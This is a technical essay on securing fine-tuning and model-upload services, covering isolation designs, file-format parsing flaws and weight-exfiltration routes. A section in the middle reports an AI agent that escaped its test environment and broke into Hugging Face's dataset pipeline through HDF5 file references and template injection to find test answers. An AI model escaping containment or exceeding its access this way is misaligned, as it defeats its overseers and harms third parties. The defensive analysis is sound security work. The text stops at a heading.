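The provider's tokenizer then turns the text into token numbers, so every number should fall within the model's vocabulary. Some training interfaces let customers send token numbers directly. Those customers could include a number beyond the end of the model's token lookup table, so the service has to check the range.

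### Training and writing the results

By the time training starts, the customer controls only token values, sequence lengths, the number of examples and the permitted settings. These can still trigger edge cases. For example, Fireworks AI lets customers exclude any message from training by giving it a weight of 0. If every message has weight 0, code that averages the loss over the trained tokens divides by zero. This should only make the customer's own job fail or fill their adapter with meaningless numbers. To reach another customer, a shape or value within the limits would have to trigger a memory-corruption bug in an operator that the provider's code already uses.

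The job then writes logs, charts and files, using the free text from the request. OpenAI passes customers' tags straight through to Weights & Biases, the charting service. If a provider's staff dashboard treated a run name as web code instead of plain text, the name could run a script in an employee's browser.

Nebius can publish the finished model to the customer's Hugging Face account if the customer supplies an access token with write permission. Nebius has to keep other customers' jobs from reading this token. The job record in its documentation includes a field for the token, but the guide doesn't show whether the service returns the real value. Logs can also expose the provider's own secrets. Apache Arrow reported in 2024 that a storage library wrote temporary Amazon cloud credentials to its logs after certain failed requests. Anyone who could read the logs could use the credentials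 until they expired, typically within an hour.

File names also matter when customers download checkpoints. Nebius returns a name with each checkpoint file, and its sample download program removes any folder names from it before saving, so an unexpected name can't overwrite files in other folders on the customer's computer.

### Jobs that exhaust the machine

A customer who can't run code may still be able to use up the provider's memory or time. A Parquet file of a few kilobytes can represent a billion copies of one eight-byte number, which take up 8 gigabytes once unpacked. Apache Arrow recommends a cap on memory for this reason. A single-colour image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels can compress to around three megabytes but take up 2.7 gigabytes once decoded at three bytes per pixel. A JSON file with 100,000 opening brackets in a row can crash a parser that calls itself once for each level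 of nesting.

A dataset can also contain text that makes the tokenizer very slow. Many tokenizers build tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring characters, and a simple version rescans the whole piece of text after every merge. This is quick for ordinary text, which is first split into short words, but a single "word" of a million characters could need about 500 billion steps. Providers can prevent this by capping the length of each record before tokenizing it.

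Limits on the dataset may not cover work that the service creates later. When a dataset includes the model's reasoning, Fireworks AI turns a conversation with N assistant turns into N training examples, each repeating the earlier conversation. A conversation with 1,000 assistant turns of 100 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in all, expands to about 27 million tokens, even with each example cut off at the company's usual default of 32,768 tokens. A limit on the number of uploaded conversations wouldn't control this growth, but a limit on tokens after expansion would.

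A customer who exhausts the GPUs of their own job mostly wastes their own money. But if a single worker reads many customers' datasets, one bad file can stop all of those customers' jobs without revealing any of their data.

### The closest recorded break-in

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face through its dataset-processing pipeline. OpenAI had been testing the agent's hacking ability, and the agent escaped its test environment and went looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the break-in to a template injection in a dataset's configuration and a loader that ran remote code.

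Eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a more precise account. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), on Bruce Schneier's blog, reproduces its summary. The agent first got in through datasets in HDF5, a format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can refer to another file for its contents, and these datasets pointed to files on the worker. One target was /proc/self/environ, where Linux lists a process's environment variables, a common place for passwords. Hugging Face's service read the files and returned their contents through its API as if they were data. The agent got secrets and the worker's source code this way, then used the template injection to run code.

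Heber (2026), who directs the group that maintains HDF5, stresses that the files were valid and the library worked as documented. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* adds that the feature dates from 1998 and that updating the library wouldn't have fixed the service's mistake. Hugging Face had given the reading process access to secrets and let strangers' files determine what it read. These were the two conditions for crossing the tenant boundary, and neither required a bug in the format's parser.

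This pipeline handled public datasets in many formats. A fine-tuning service that accepts only JSON lines wouldn't have opened the HDF5 files, and it doesn't need to accept a dataset configuration with templates. The case is better evidence about services that accept many formats, or that reuse a general dataset loader behind a simple upload form.

No public report of a break-in through a data-only fine-tuning API appears to exist as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that such services are safe, because few companies run them, outsiders can't inspect their workers, and a provider can fix a flaw in its own systems without publishing a vulnerability notice. Providers may also miss attacks. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, largely from logs it recovered from the agent's own staging machine. An attacker who read one password list through a dataset and then stopped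 would have left much less evidence.

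## What isolation does a data-only service still need?

If an attacker takes over the training process through a flaw in dataset handling, the harm depends on how much access the process has beyond what it needs. Some of the data it can read is needed for training.

| What the process can read | Why it is there | Does the attacker gain anything? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own examples | The job trains on them | No |
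| Other customers' examples and adapters | Several jobs share memory, a disk or a broad storage permission | Yes, but the provider can remove them |
| The base model's weights | No job can train without them | Only if the weights are secret |
| The service's credentials | The job fetches data, saves results and reports progress | Yes, but the provider can remove most of them |

### When the base model is secret

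When a service tunes a proprietary model, the weights are usually the most valuable thing in the process. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying and train away its safeguards, and the provider can't recall the copy the way it can change a stolen password. The base weights need little protection on a service such as Tinker, where Thinking Machines tunes only open-weight models.

The size of the weights file offers little protection. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 19 minutes, less time than many training jobs take.

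Even without a network connection, a hijacked trainer can write pieces of the base model into the file meant for the finished adapter. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds 1/128 as many numbers as the matrix. If customers can download their adapters, an attacker could therefore use 128 jobs to copy every matrix that LoRA adapts, even if the provider checks that each adapter has the right size. A provider can prevent this by serving the tuned model and never handing over the file, as OpenAI does.

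### One worker per job: Amazon Bedrock

The simplest way to protect customers from each other is to give each job its own worker, a machine or group of machines that handles nothing else while the job runs. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using and tuning models from several companies, does this, and AWS has documented much of it.

The customer keeps the dataset in their own storage bucket and creates a role, a named set of permissions that another party can take on temporarily. The template in AWS's *Model customization access and security* lets Bedrock read the buckets that hold the training and validation data, and read from and write to an output bucket. The customer can limit the role to a single folder.

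The role also specifies who may use it. Because all customers send requests to the same service, one customer might trick Bedrock into using another's role, a weakness known as the confused deputy problem. The template guards against this by requiring that requests come from the customer's own account, and it can restrict the role to that account's tuning jobs. AWS describes these conditions as optional, but they would be better as defaults because a customer who leaves them out has no way to notice that the protection is missing.

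The customer then submits the job through AWS's *create_model_customization_job*, which requires the role. AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a summary of a talk at AWS's security conference, describes the next step. Software in Bedrock's own account starts a training job in a separate "model deployment account". The job runs on SageMaker, AWS's general training service, which sets up the machines. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps a dedicated deployment account for each company whose models it offers, and those companies can't access these accounts.

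The job now has to reach data in the customer's account. If the customer specifies a private network in the request, Bedrock creates a network interface (a virtual network card) there, and the job reads the data through it. The customer's firewall rules apply to the interface, and the customer can block connections to the bucket from outside that network. Bedrock labels each interface with the job's identifier, and the role lets it create or delete only interfaces with such a label.

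The tuned model stays in the deployment account. Bedrock encrypts it with AWS's keys by default, or with a key that the customer controls. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that, with a customer's key, Bedrock holds a permission to use the key for as long as the model exists. Bedrock uses it to create narrower permissions for single operations, such as a training run, which expire when the operation ends. The customer can withdraw the main permission at any time, and Bedrock then can't open the model. AWS deletes its copy of the training data after the job, but warns that a tuned model can repeat some of that data in its answers, so the model file needs as much protection as the dataset.

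An attacker who exploited a dataset flaw in this design would gain little on the customer's side. The role gives access only to the attacker's own buckets, and the interface connects only to the attacker's own network. The permissions on Amazon's side matter more, because the job must read the base weights and save the tuned model. If its permission to save covered every customer's models, the attacker might reach them, and only the encryption keys would still protect them. The two guides describe the permissions that customers grant, but not those that Amazon gives its own workers.

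The network interface protects an honest customer's data from the public internet, but a malicious customer controls the network it connects to. If the process that holds secret weights can also use the interface, it can send the weights to that network. Amazon may well keep that process from using the interface, or allow only storage traffic through it.

### How Amazon handles its own Nova models

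Customers can also tune Amazon's proprietary Nova models outside Bedrock. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* lists two other platforms, SageMaker training jobs and SageMaker HyperPod, where customers create and manage their own cluster. SageMaker normally runs the customer's own training code, so Amazon needs a way to keep the weights from customers who have much more direct access to the machines than they do on Bedrock.

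To customize Nova, customers supply a "recipe", a configuration file that tells SageMaker how to run the job. According to AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models*, they can't log in to the training machine, even to check its memory use, "due to security controls in place". For the same stated reason, they can't use SageMaker's warm pools, which keep a machine running after a job so the next one starts sooner. HyperPod customers need a restricted instance group, which AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker AI* calls "a specialized isolated environment".

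Checkpoints go to a bucket that Amazon owns. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod*, customers can use a checkpoint there for evaluation or to run the model in Bedrock. Keeping it there matters most after full fine-tuning, when the checkpoint contains every weight and most of them are probably still close to the originals. Customers of SageMaker training jobs can have the bucket's contents encrypted with their own key, but according to the HyperPod guide, HyperPod's buckets don't support this.

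Protecting the weights is the most likely reason for these limits, though AWS doesn't say so. In February 2026 AWS also began letting customers serve tuned Nova models on SageMaker machines. The sample code in AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* runs Amazon's own container with network isolation, which blocks the container's outbound connections. The sample has only a placeholder for the bucket that holds the model files, so it doesn't show whether the files ever leave Amazon's storage.

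### Many customers on one copy of the model

Instead of running a worker for each job, a service can use a shared trainer, which trains many customers' LoRA adapters on one copy of the base model. The clearest public examples are training-step APIs, but a service that accepts only datasets could run the same kind of trainer.

According to Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood*, Tinker assigns each job to a pool of machines that work in lockstep. In every "clock cycle", the pool computes gradients and updates weights for several LoRA models, often from different users. Thinking Machines compares the pool to "a single large training run" that the models share.

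For an example x that customer c sent, one layer of the shared model computes

y = Wx + B_c A_c x

where W is the frozen base matrix and A_c and B_c are that customer's LoRA matrices. The gradient for A_c and B_c should come only from c's own examples, so in principle a batch can mix ten customers' examples without mixing what their models learn. Full fine-tuning can't work this way, because each update would change W for everybody.

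Sharing one copy of the model among customers saves a lot of memory. With rank-16 adapters on a model of 70 billion weights, each customer needs roughly 9 gigabytes for the adapter, its gradient and the optimizer state (running averages of past gradients that the trainer uses to choose the next update), assuming four bytes per number and an adapter 0.8% the size of the model. Ten customers would need about 1,490 gigabytes on separate workers, compared with about 230 on one shared copy, before counting working memory for the examples. Sharing also lets the pool work for other customers when one is idle. For example, a Tinker customer's program may spend a minute scoring answers on its own machine between calls.

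The drawback of sharing a process is that the trainer's own bookkeeping must keep customers separate. The operating system and the GPU normally stop separate processes from reading each other's memory, but code within one process can read all of its arrays. The trainer typically labels each example with its adapter's number, and customers stay separate only as long as every step uses the right number.

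Moritz and Griggs describe SkyRL tx, an open-source engine of the same kind, as having a server that takes requests from different users, a database that tracks models and checkpoints, and an engine that batches requests across users. A wrong entry in such a database could combine two customers' work even if no one attacked the service.

What a mix-up would do depends on what got mixed:

- If the trainer runs one customer's prompts through another's adapter, the first customer gets answers from the second's private model, and those answers may repeat its training data.
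- If it adds one customer's gradient to another's adapter, the second customer's model learns from the first's examples. The second customer can then download the result, and neither of them may ever find out.
- If it swaps optimizer state, the next updates move partly in a direction that came from someone else's data. With a common setting, each step keeps 90% of the running average of gradients, so about a third of the foreign part remains after ten steps and half a percent after fifty. The changes it made to the weights stay.

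Some mistakes let customers interfere with each other's training without revealing data. Training programs often limit a gradient g to a maximum size L by multiplying it by L/‖g‖ when its overall size, ‖g‖, exceeds L. A shared trainer has to calculate ‖g‖ separately for each adapter. If it calculated a single size across all the adapters, one customer with a very large gradient would shrink everyone's updates to almost nothing.

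Recovery from failures adds another chance for error, because the restored weights and optimizer state must go back to the right customers. Thinking Machines says on its *Tinker* product page that when a GPU fails, the service restores the training state on healthy machines and retries the work.

An attacker who exploits a dataset flaw to run code inside a shared trainer doesn't need any of these mistakes. They can read every adapter in memory and every example that passes through until someone notices. The same flaw exposes almost nothing on a worker used only by the attacker.

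### Tracking ownership inside the GPU

Recent research suggests that a provider could keep the shared copy and rely less on the framework. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that serve models to many users at once. They first showed the danger by exploiting an old vLLM flaw that lets an attacker run code. They replaced the function that looks up each request's stored context with one that always returned the first user's. When two test users, Alice and Bob, sent greetings at the same moment, both got a reply addressed to Alice.

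Their system, GIFT, is designed as if an attacker already controlled the serving framework. Each user has an encryption key, and the framework handles only encrypted text. Only a small separate program, the monitor, controls the GPUs. It decrypts the text just before the GPU needs it and records which user owns each region of GPU memory. Whenever the framework submits an operation, the monitor checks the operation's inputs against these records and blocks the operation if the inputs belong to different users. Results leave the GPU encrypted with their owner's key.

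The monitor has about 5,600 lines of code, compared with 2.4 million for PyTorch, so it is far easier to check. The tracking reduced throughput by at most 4.1% on ordinary GPUs. A stronger version, which also protects users from the service's operator, reduced throughput by up to 10.7%.

GIFT doesn't yet do this for training. Its library covers 29 families of GPU operations used in serving, and a trainer would also need rules for computing gradients and updating adapters. The rule that each piece of private memory has one owner suits LoRA, since each adapter should learn only from its owner's examples. But operations that add numbers across a whole batch, such as the size calculation above, would break the rule unless the provider rewrote them.

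The bigger gap is that Shi and colleagues leave out attacks that corrupt results, assuming users will notice bad answers. But a customer may not notice that a hijacked trainer has slightly altered their model. GIFT also turns text into tokens on users' own devices, whereas a data-only service does this with its own software, which would have to see the plain text.

### A minimum set of controls

A data-only provider doesn't have to wait for such research, because it can decide what each program in the job can access. It can start by separating parsing from training. One process reads the customer's file, decodes any images and converts the text to token IDs. This process has no GPU, no weights, no network and no access to other jobs. It passes only plain arrays of numbers to the trainer, which checks that every token falls within the vocabulary and that no example is too long. Ten thousand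 examples of 500 tokens take up 20 megabytes at four bytes per token, so the extra copy adds almost no overhead.

An attacker who takes over the parser can then read their own dataset and send the trainer any token IDs they like, most of which they could already choose by writing the text. The service still has to start a new parser process for each job, or the attacker could stay in the old one and read the next customer's file.

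Neither the parser nor the trainer should hold credentials that last longer or grant more access than the job requires. A small fetching program can take on a role like Bedrock's, copy the dataset in and exit before the parser opens the file. A separate program can save the result, with permission to write only to that job's folder. Long jobs may outlast a temporary credential, but the program that saves the results can request a new one.

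With those programs in place, the trainer needs no outbound network. A relay can pass training charts to an outside service, but it should accept only a fixed set of numbers at a limited rate. A provider with secret weights should also keep the finished model on its own systems, as Amazon does with Nova checkpoints. If it must let customers download adapters, it can at least check their shape and watch for accounts that repeatedly run the same small job.

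Whether each customer needs a separate training process depends on the data. Sharing a trainer is reasonable for public data or a student's experiment, but hard to justify for medical notes or unreleased source code, because one bookkeeping error could train another customer's model on a hospital's records. Fireworks AI sells both arrangements, but presents them as differing in cost, speed and features. Customers with sensitive data need to know that the choice also determines whether they share a training process with other customers.

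Finally, each job should start on a fresh worker, with an empty disk, cleared GPU memory and newly started programs. Otherwise an attacker can leave a program running when the next customer's job starts, or read what the previous customer left behind. Amazon's ban on warm pools for Nova has this effect, though that may not be its purpose. A fresh worker has to load the model again. At two gigabytes per second, loading 140 gigabytes takes 70 seconds, which is acceptable for a fifteen-minute job. How strong the barrier between workers must be, including whether each needs its own virtual machine, depends partly on whether customers can run code on them.

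A shared trainer can't restart for every job, because other customers' jobs are always running. It can restart on a schedule, say once a day, and reload each customer's state from storage. Tinker already has to do something similar when a GPU fails. A daily restart would limit an intruder to a day's worth of other customers' data, as long as the saved state can't reintroduce the intruder's code.

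## What changes when customers upload weights or adapters?

A saved model can bring an intruder's code back into a trainer only if a program runs part of the file when opening it. Uploaded models carry the same risk, and an attacker may have written every byte of them. An uploaded model usually comes as a folder laid out for Hugging Face's Transformers library, so a host that checks only the weights will open the rest of the folder unchecked.

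| Part of the upload | Usual file | What it does on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | *model.safetensors* | Inert data: numbers for the model to use |
| Model configuration | *config.json* | Selects the model code to run and sets the number and size of its layers |
| Tokenizer | *tokenizer.json*, *tokenizer_config.json*, *tokenizer.model* | Mostly vocabulary, but selects the tokenizer code and may contain search patterns |
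| Chat template | *chat_template.jinja*, or a field in *tokenizer_config.json* | A small program |
| Adapter configuration | *adapter_config.json* | Selects the layers to change |
| Training state | Optimizer and random-number files | Often pickle, so possibly a program |
| Python files | Any name ending in *.py* | A program |

A file that selects code can't add a program to the server, but it can determine which installed program runs and what numbers that program gets. The Transformers library includes code for hundreds of model types, many of them rarely used, so letting customers select any of them gives an attacker a lot of code to search for flaws.

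The Transformers library runs a model's own Python files only if the user turns on the *trust_remote_code* setting. A host that turns it on for customers' uploads is running a code-accepting service, even if the upload form mentions only weights.

A customer who wants to resume an interrupted run has to upload training state as well as weights, and the extra files are often pickle. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Transformers package* includes a 2026 flaw in how Transformers resumed runs. It loaded the saved state of the random-number generator without PyTorch's restricted loader, so with PyTorch versions before 2.6 a malicious file could run code. A host that requires safe weight formats is still exposed to malicious pickle files if it accepts them as training state.

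### How safetensors works

Most hosts now ask for the safetensors format, which Hugging Face designed. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header. The header comes next, written in JSON, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and offsets (the positions where its data begins and ends). The rest of the file is raw numbers, and the format has no instruction to import or call anything.

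The reader can check each tensor with one multiplication:

end − begin = (product of the shape) × (bytes per number)

A 1 × 16 × 256 tensor of 16-bit numbers takes up 1 × 16 × 256 × 2 = 8,192 bytes. If its data begins at offset 0, it must end at offset 8,192, and the program reading the file should reject it if the header gives a different end offset.

According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the library also rejects headers above 100 megabytes and tensors whose addresses overlap. Without the overlap rule, a header could point a thousand tensors at the same gigabyte of data, and a program that copied each one would need a terabyte of memory.

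Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a security review of the safetensors library, reported no high-severity problems but found that the library failed to compare the header with the size of the data section. An attacker could append anything to a file without making it invalid, or build a file that was valid in two formats at once. A scanner might then approve the weights while another program opened the same file as something else. The format's rules now require the header to account for every byte of data.

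A safetensors file contains no code, but the program that reads it still has to make these checks. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, also stores tensors as plain numbers, and two programs that read it had serious flaws in 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes one in llama.cpp, a program for running models. Computers store sizes in a fixed number of bits, and a size too large for those bits wraps around to a smaller one. A crafted file could make a tensor of several exabytes appear to need 4 megabytes, and llama.cpp would then write past the end of the memory it had set aside.

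The other flaw, in a program called Ollama, leaked data from memory. *Bleeding Llama* explains that a file could declare a tensor larger than the data it contained. When Ollama converted the model to lower-precision numbers, it read past the end of that data into its own memory. An older C++ loader for the same format compared the two sizes and rejected such files. According to trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama*, the leaked memory ended up in a model file that the attacker could send elsewhere, and Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1.

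The same mistake would be worse on a hosted service. If one long-running process converted every customer's uploads, its memory could hold another customer's weights, which an attacker would receive as part of their own converted model.

### What Bedrock's import rules remove

Amazon Bedrock's Custom Model Import is the best-documented upload service with strict rules. It serves the uploaded model without training it further, but a training service that starts from uploaded weights has to open the same kinds of files. As in its tuning jobs, Bedrock reads the files through a role that the customer grants. According to AWS's *Submit a model import job*, the job then detects the architecture (the model's design) and checks that Bedrock supports it. AWS lists the limits in *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*.

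| Rule | What it removes | What stays reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in safetensors only | Pickle checkpoints | The header parser, tensor shapes and values |
| A fixed list of architectures, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen2 and GPT-OSS | Customers' own model code and most model classes in Transformers | Code for the listed models, with sizes the customer sets |
| Fourteen tokenizer classes | Customers' own tokenizer code | Vocabulary files and the patterns in them |
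| Under 200 GB for text models or 100 GB for multimodal ones, with context under 128K tokens | The largest demands on memory | Awkward combinations within the limits |
| Customers convert the model to Hugging Face's format | Conversion scripts on the server | Nothing from those scripts |

At two bytes per weight, 200 gigabytes allows about 100 billion weights.

The conversion rule also protects Bedrock from flaws in the scripts that translate older checkpoints, which are among the weaker parts of Transformers. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a conversion function that executed text from the checkpoint as Python. Snyk's *transformers@5.2.0 vulnerabilities* also lists a code-injection flaw in a conversion function. Bedrock's customers run such scripts on their own machines, so a malicious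 checkpoint would harm the customer who converted it.

The architecture list leaves customers more choices than a data-only service does. AWS lets customers train a model from scratch and change its number of attention heads, number of layers and context length, none of which a dataset can change. A configuration could set zero heads, which would make a division fail, or a vocabulary smaller than the tokenizer's highest token ID, which would make a table lookup fail. The server has to catch both errors first.

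The architecture name is also only a label supplied by the customer. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (ramiroez.people.aws.dev, 2026), a compatibility guide checked against the documentation on 12 August, reports that Bedrock matches the name in *config.json*. Moonshot AI's Kimi-Dev-72B qualifies because it is a tuned Qwen2.5 model and has that model's architecture name. Relabelling a model with a different structure doesn't work. Qwen 3.8, for example, fails to load because the older Qwen code has no place for its 621 linear-attention tensors. A wrong label does no harm as long as the loader checks every tensor against the structure it expects.

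The closed list means customers have to wait for new models. The same guide found that Bedrock could import none of five flagship families it checked, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Even the 19.3-gigabyte Qwen3.5-9B can't be imported, purely because of its architecture. All five flagships run on SageMaker, where customers bring their own container. AWS therefore sells both designs, and customers who want the newest models have to use the code-accepting one.

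### Does the stated library version have known flaws?

In August 2026, AWS listed Transformers 4.51.3 in its documentation as the version Bedrock supports and told customers to fine-tune with it. That version was released on 14 April 2025, and Snyk's *transformers* page lists ten high-severity and six medium-severity known vulnerabilities in it.

Under Bedrock's rules, customers can't trigger most of the flaws that GitLab describes. Several involve regular expressions, or search patterns, that can run very slowly. The pattern (a+)+b looks for groups of the letter "a" followed by a "b". Given thirty letters "a" and no "b", a simple matcher may try more than 500 million ways of dividing them into groups before it gives up. One such flaw is in the code for Donut, a document-reading model, and another is in the Marian tokenizer. Bedrock's lists include neither Donut nor the Marian tokenizer.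 A third affects the conversion of TensorFlow weight names, which a safetensors import shouldn't need. The random-number flaw requires a file that Bedrock doesn't ask for.

A tokenizer file can include its own patterns even if the host restricts tokenizer classes. The host therefore needs a time limit on tokenizing and should run it in a process that serves only that customer.

The flaw described in OSV's *CVE-2026-9856* (2026) fits Bedrock's inputs better. A tokenizer configuration can contain several named chat templates, and when Transformers saved them to disk, it used each name as a file name without checking it. A name containing "../" could put a file of the attacker's choice outside the intended folder. On a server, overwriting the right file can lead to running code. OSV lists versions up to 5.8.0.dev0 as affected, which includes 4.51.3, and lists 5.10.0 as the fixed version.

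Bedrock accepts several named templates in one configuration file. An import would trigger the flaw only if it re-saved the tokenizer through the vulnerable function, and AWS doesn't document whether imports do this. Accepting only an agreed set of names, such as "default" and "tool_use", would block this attack in any version.

The stated version, 4.51.3, also doesn't reliably show what code Bedrock runs. Bedrock's architecture list includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which came out in August 2025, four months after that version. Bedrock must have newer or separate code for at least those models, and an outsider can't tell which flaws that code has.

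### Configuration files that loaded code

Older software was safer in one recent case. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes CVE-2026-4372, in which a single field in *config.json* could make Transformers download and run a stranger's Python package, even if the user had left *trust_remote_code* off.

The flaw came from two design choices in Transformers. The library copied every field in the file into its own settings, including private settings that users were never meant to change. One private setting could name a package of fast GPU routines on the Hugging Face Hub, and the library downloaded and ran whatever package that setting named. The attack worked only if the optional *kernels* package was installed, as it commonly is on GPU machines.

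Pluto Security traced the vulnerable path to version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025, and Hugging Face fixed it in 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026. GitLab lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's range is more convincing because the company identified when the necessary code was added. If that range is right, version 4.51.3 is safe from this flaw. A provider that updated promptly between the August and March releases would have been exposed.

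A list of allowed architectures wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the malicious file could describe an ordinary Llama model. It would have stopped attacks through a similar flaw in LightGlue, an image-matching model, where a value in the uploaded configuration overrode the user's refusal to run outside code. GitLab lists 5.5.0 as the fixed version.

A stronger defence is for the host to rebuild the configuration. It reads the customer's file with a plain JSON parser, takes only the fields it knows, checks each value and writes a new file for the library to load, so unexpected fields never reach the library. Bedrock does something similar for one setting in Llama 3 models. It replaces the customer's *rope_scaling* values, which control how the model represents positions in long text, with its own constants. AWS doesn't give security as the reason.

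### Chat templates are programs

Bedrock doesn't apply a default chat template to imported models, so customers who want to send conversations as lists of messages have to upload one. According to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, Bedrock accepts Jinja templates, either in their own file or inside the tokenizer configuration. The sample template loops over the messages and adds a standard system instruction if the conversation lacks one. Bedrock runs the template on its own servers for each request that contains a list of messages.

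The customer supplies the template, so the interpreter has to be safe even if the template is malicious. Ordinary Jinja isn't, because templates can read the attributes of Python objects. An attacker can start from a string and follow Python's internal attributes to functions that run commands. Jinja's sandbox blocks the known routes, though not perfectly.

The sandbox also doesn't limit how long a template runs. It caps a single numeric range at 100,000 values, but two nested loops of that length take ten billion steps. The host needs a separate time limit and should run the template in a process with no secrets or network access. Another option is MiniJinja, a Rust version of Jinja, which has no Python objects for a template to reach and can stop a template after a set number of steps.

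Any check also has to inspect the template that will run. If a folder contains both a separate template file and a template in the tokenizer configuration, Bedrock uses the separate file. A scanner that read only the configuration would approve a harmless template while the server ran the other one.

AWS also documents a way for customers to apply the template on their own machine and send the finished text, so the server doesn't run the template. A host that offered only this option would not need to defend against customer-written templates, but its customers would lose a convenient interface.

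### Adapters in a shared server

Bedrock requires customers to merge a LoRA adapter into the base weights before importing the model, according to *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import now generally available*, HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy of AWS's launch announcement. The server therefore never receives an adapter configuration, but the merged model takes more storage. For a model with 70 billion weights, a 1.1-gigabyte adapter becomes a 140-gigabyte model, and two customers' models can no longer share one copy of the base.

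Hosts that accept adapters usually receive two files in the format of PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library. The weights come in safetensors, or in a pickle-based *.bin* file that a host should refuse. The configuration gives the rank, a scaling factor and *target_modules*, which identifies the model layers to change. That field can be a list of names or a regular expression, and a regular expression can cause the same slow searches as a tokenizer pattern. PEFT also has optional fields that name Python modules to import. These normally select installed code, but they are much more dangerous if an attacker has placed a file where Python looks for modules.

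A host can check an adapter more tightly than a whole model because it already has the base model. Suppose the base has a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the customer declares rank 16. The adapter's matrix A must then be 16 × 4,096 and its matrix B must be 4,096 × 16, each exactly 131,072 bytes in 16-bit numbers. The host can allow only a short list of ranks, work out every permitted tensor name and shape in advance, and reject everything else.

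Where the host loads an adapter matters as much as what the adapter contains, because a flaw in adapter loading on a shared server would expose other customers' prompts and adapters. vLLM's developers warn against enabling runtime adapter loading in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted.

Separating the parser from the trainer, as for datasets, works here too. A short-lived process opens the upload and writes the checked numbers to a file in the provider's own layout, and the shared server reads only that file. The server still handles numbers that the customer chose, but it never parses the customer's configuration. The extra step adds little time because a 1.1-gigabyte adapter takes seconds to copy.

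### Models that a host fetches by name

Some customers give the host the name of a model on the Hugging Face Hub instead of uploading weights, as Together AI's "bring your own model" option allows. The host then depends on whoever controls that name.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how control of a model's name can pass to someone else. Hub names have the form author/model, and when an author deletes their account, anyone can register the account name again. An attacker can then publish a different model at the old address, and every program that refers to the model by name will fetch the attacker's version.

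Transfers create a less visible version of the problem. If a company moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so nothing appears to break. If the company later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect.

The researchers tried this on Google's Vertex AI, which offered models from the Hub for direct deployment. They found models that Google still listed as verified but whose creators had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained control of the environment that hosted it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the customer's endpoint.

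On Vertex AI, an outsider could reach the machine, but Google had confined the environment to a dedicated container with limited permissions. The immediate victim would have been the customer who picked the model. Google has scanned daily for abandoned names since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks deployment of the affected models, though a name can still go undetected for up to a day between scans.

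Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a model to a specific commit, which identifies one version of its files, or copying it to storage that the organisation controls. Copying is better for a host because the copy still works after the original disappears. Both methods fix which bytes the host loads, but they don't show that those bytes are safe, and neither does a model's popularity. Pluto Security cites a malicious repository that became the Hub's top trending entry in 2026 and had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Its victims had to run a script themselves, so a host that only loaded the weights would not have been affected.

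This applies to data-only services too. A provider that includes a public model in its menu of base models should use a copy it has already checked rather than fetch the current version when a job starts.

### When an upload service is still data-only

A service that accepts weights or adapters is still data-only if it runs no part of the upload as a program and every name in the upload selects from a list the provider wrote. Customers then control tensor shapes and values as well as the dataset, but they gain no intended way to run code.

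Bedrock's import is close to data-only. As AWS documents them, the weights, architecture and tokenizer class satisfy the test, but the chat template doesn't, because Bedrock runs it. Many customers may never upload a template, but the provider has to plan for those who do. Removing server-side templates would make the service data-only, though keeping them is reasonable if the interpreter is restricted and can reach only that customer's data.

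A service that loads any Hub model with *trust_remote_code* on fails the test and needs the isolation of a code-accepting service. That need is obvious when customers bring their own containers, as on SageMaker. A host that accepts whatever Transformers can open and assumes that a folder of weights is only data is riskier, because it lets customers do most of what they could do on a code-accepting service, perhaps without the isolation.

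Whether an uploaded file can run code can also change after the upload. According to AWS's *Invoke your imported model*, Bedrock removes idle models from its hardware and restores them when a customer next calls them. A host that works this way may open the same files many times over months, with newer software each time. If such a host had upgraded from Transformers 4.51.3 to 4.56.0 and passed customers' original configurations to the library, a file it had accepted a year earlier could have started running code.

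## Can customers write their own losses and graders without running code beside the model?

Many customers want to write their own loss or grader to change what training optimizes for. Both are functions, and running them inside the training process would put untrusted code next to the model's weights. The function can instead run elsewhere, such as on the customer's own computer, and exchange only numbers and text with the training process.

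### How Tinker trains on a loss it never receives

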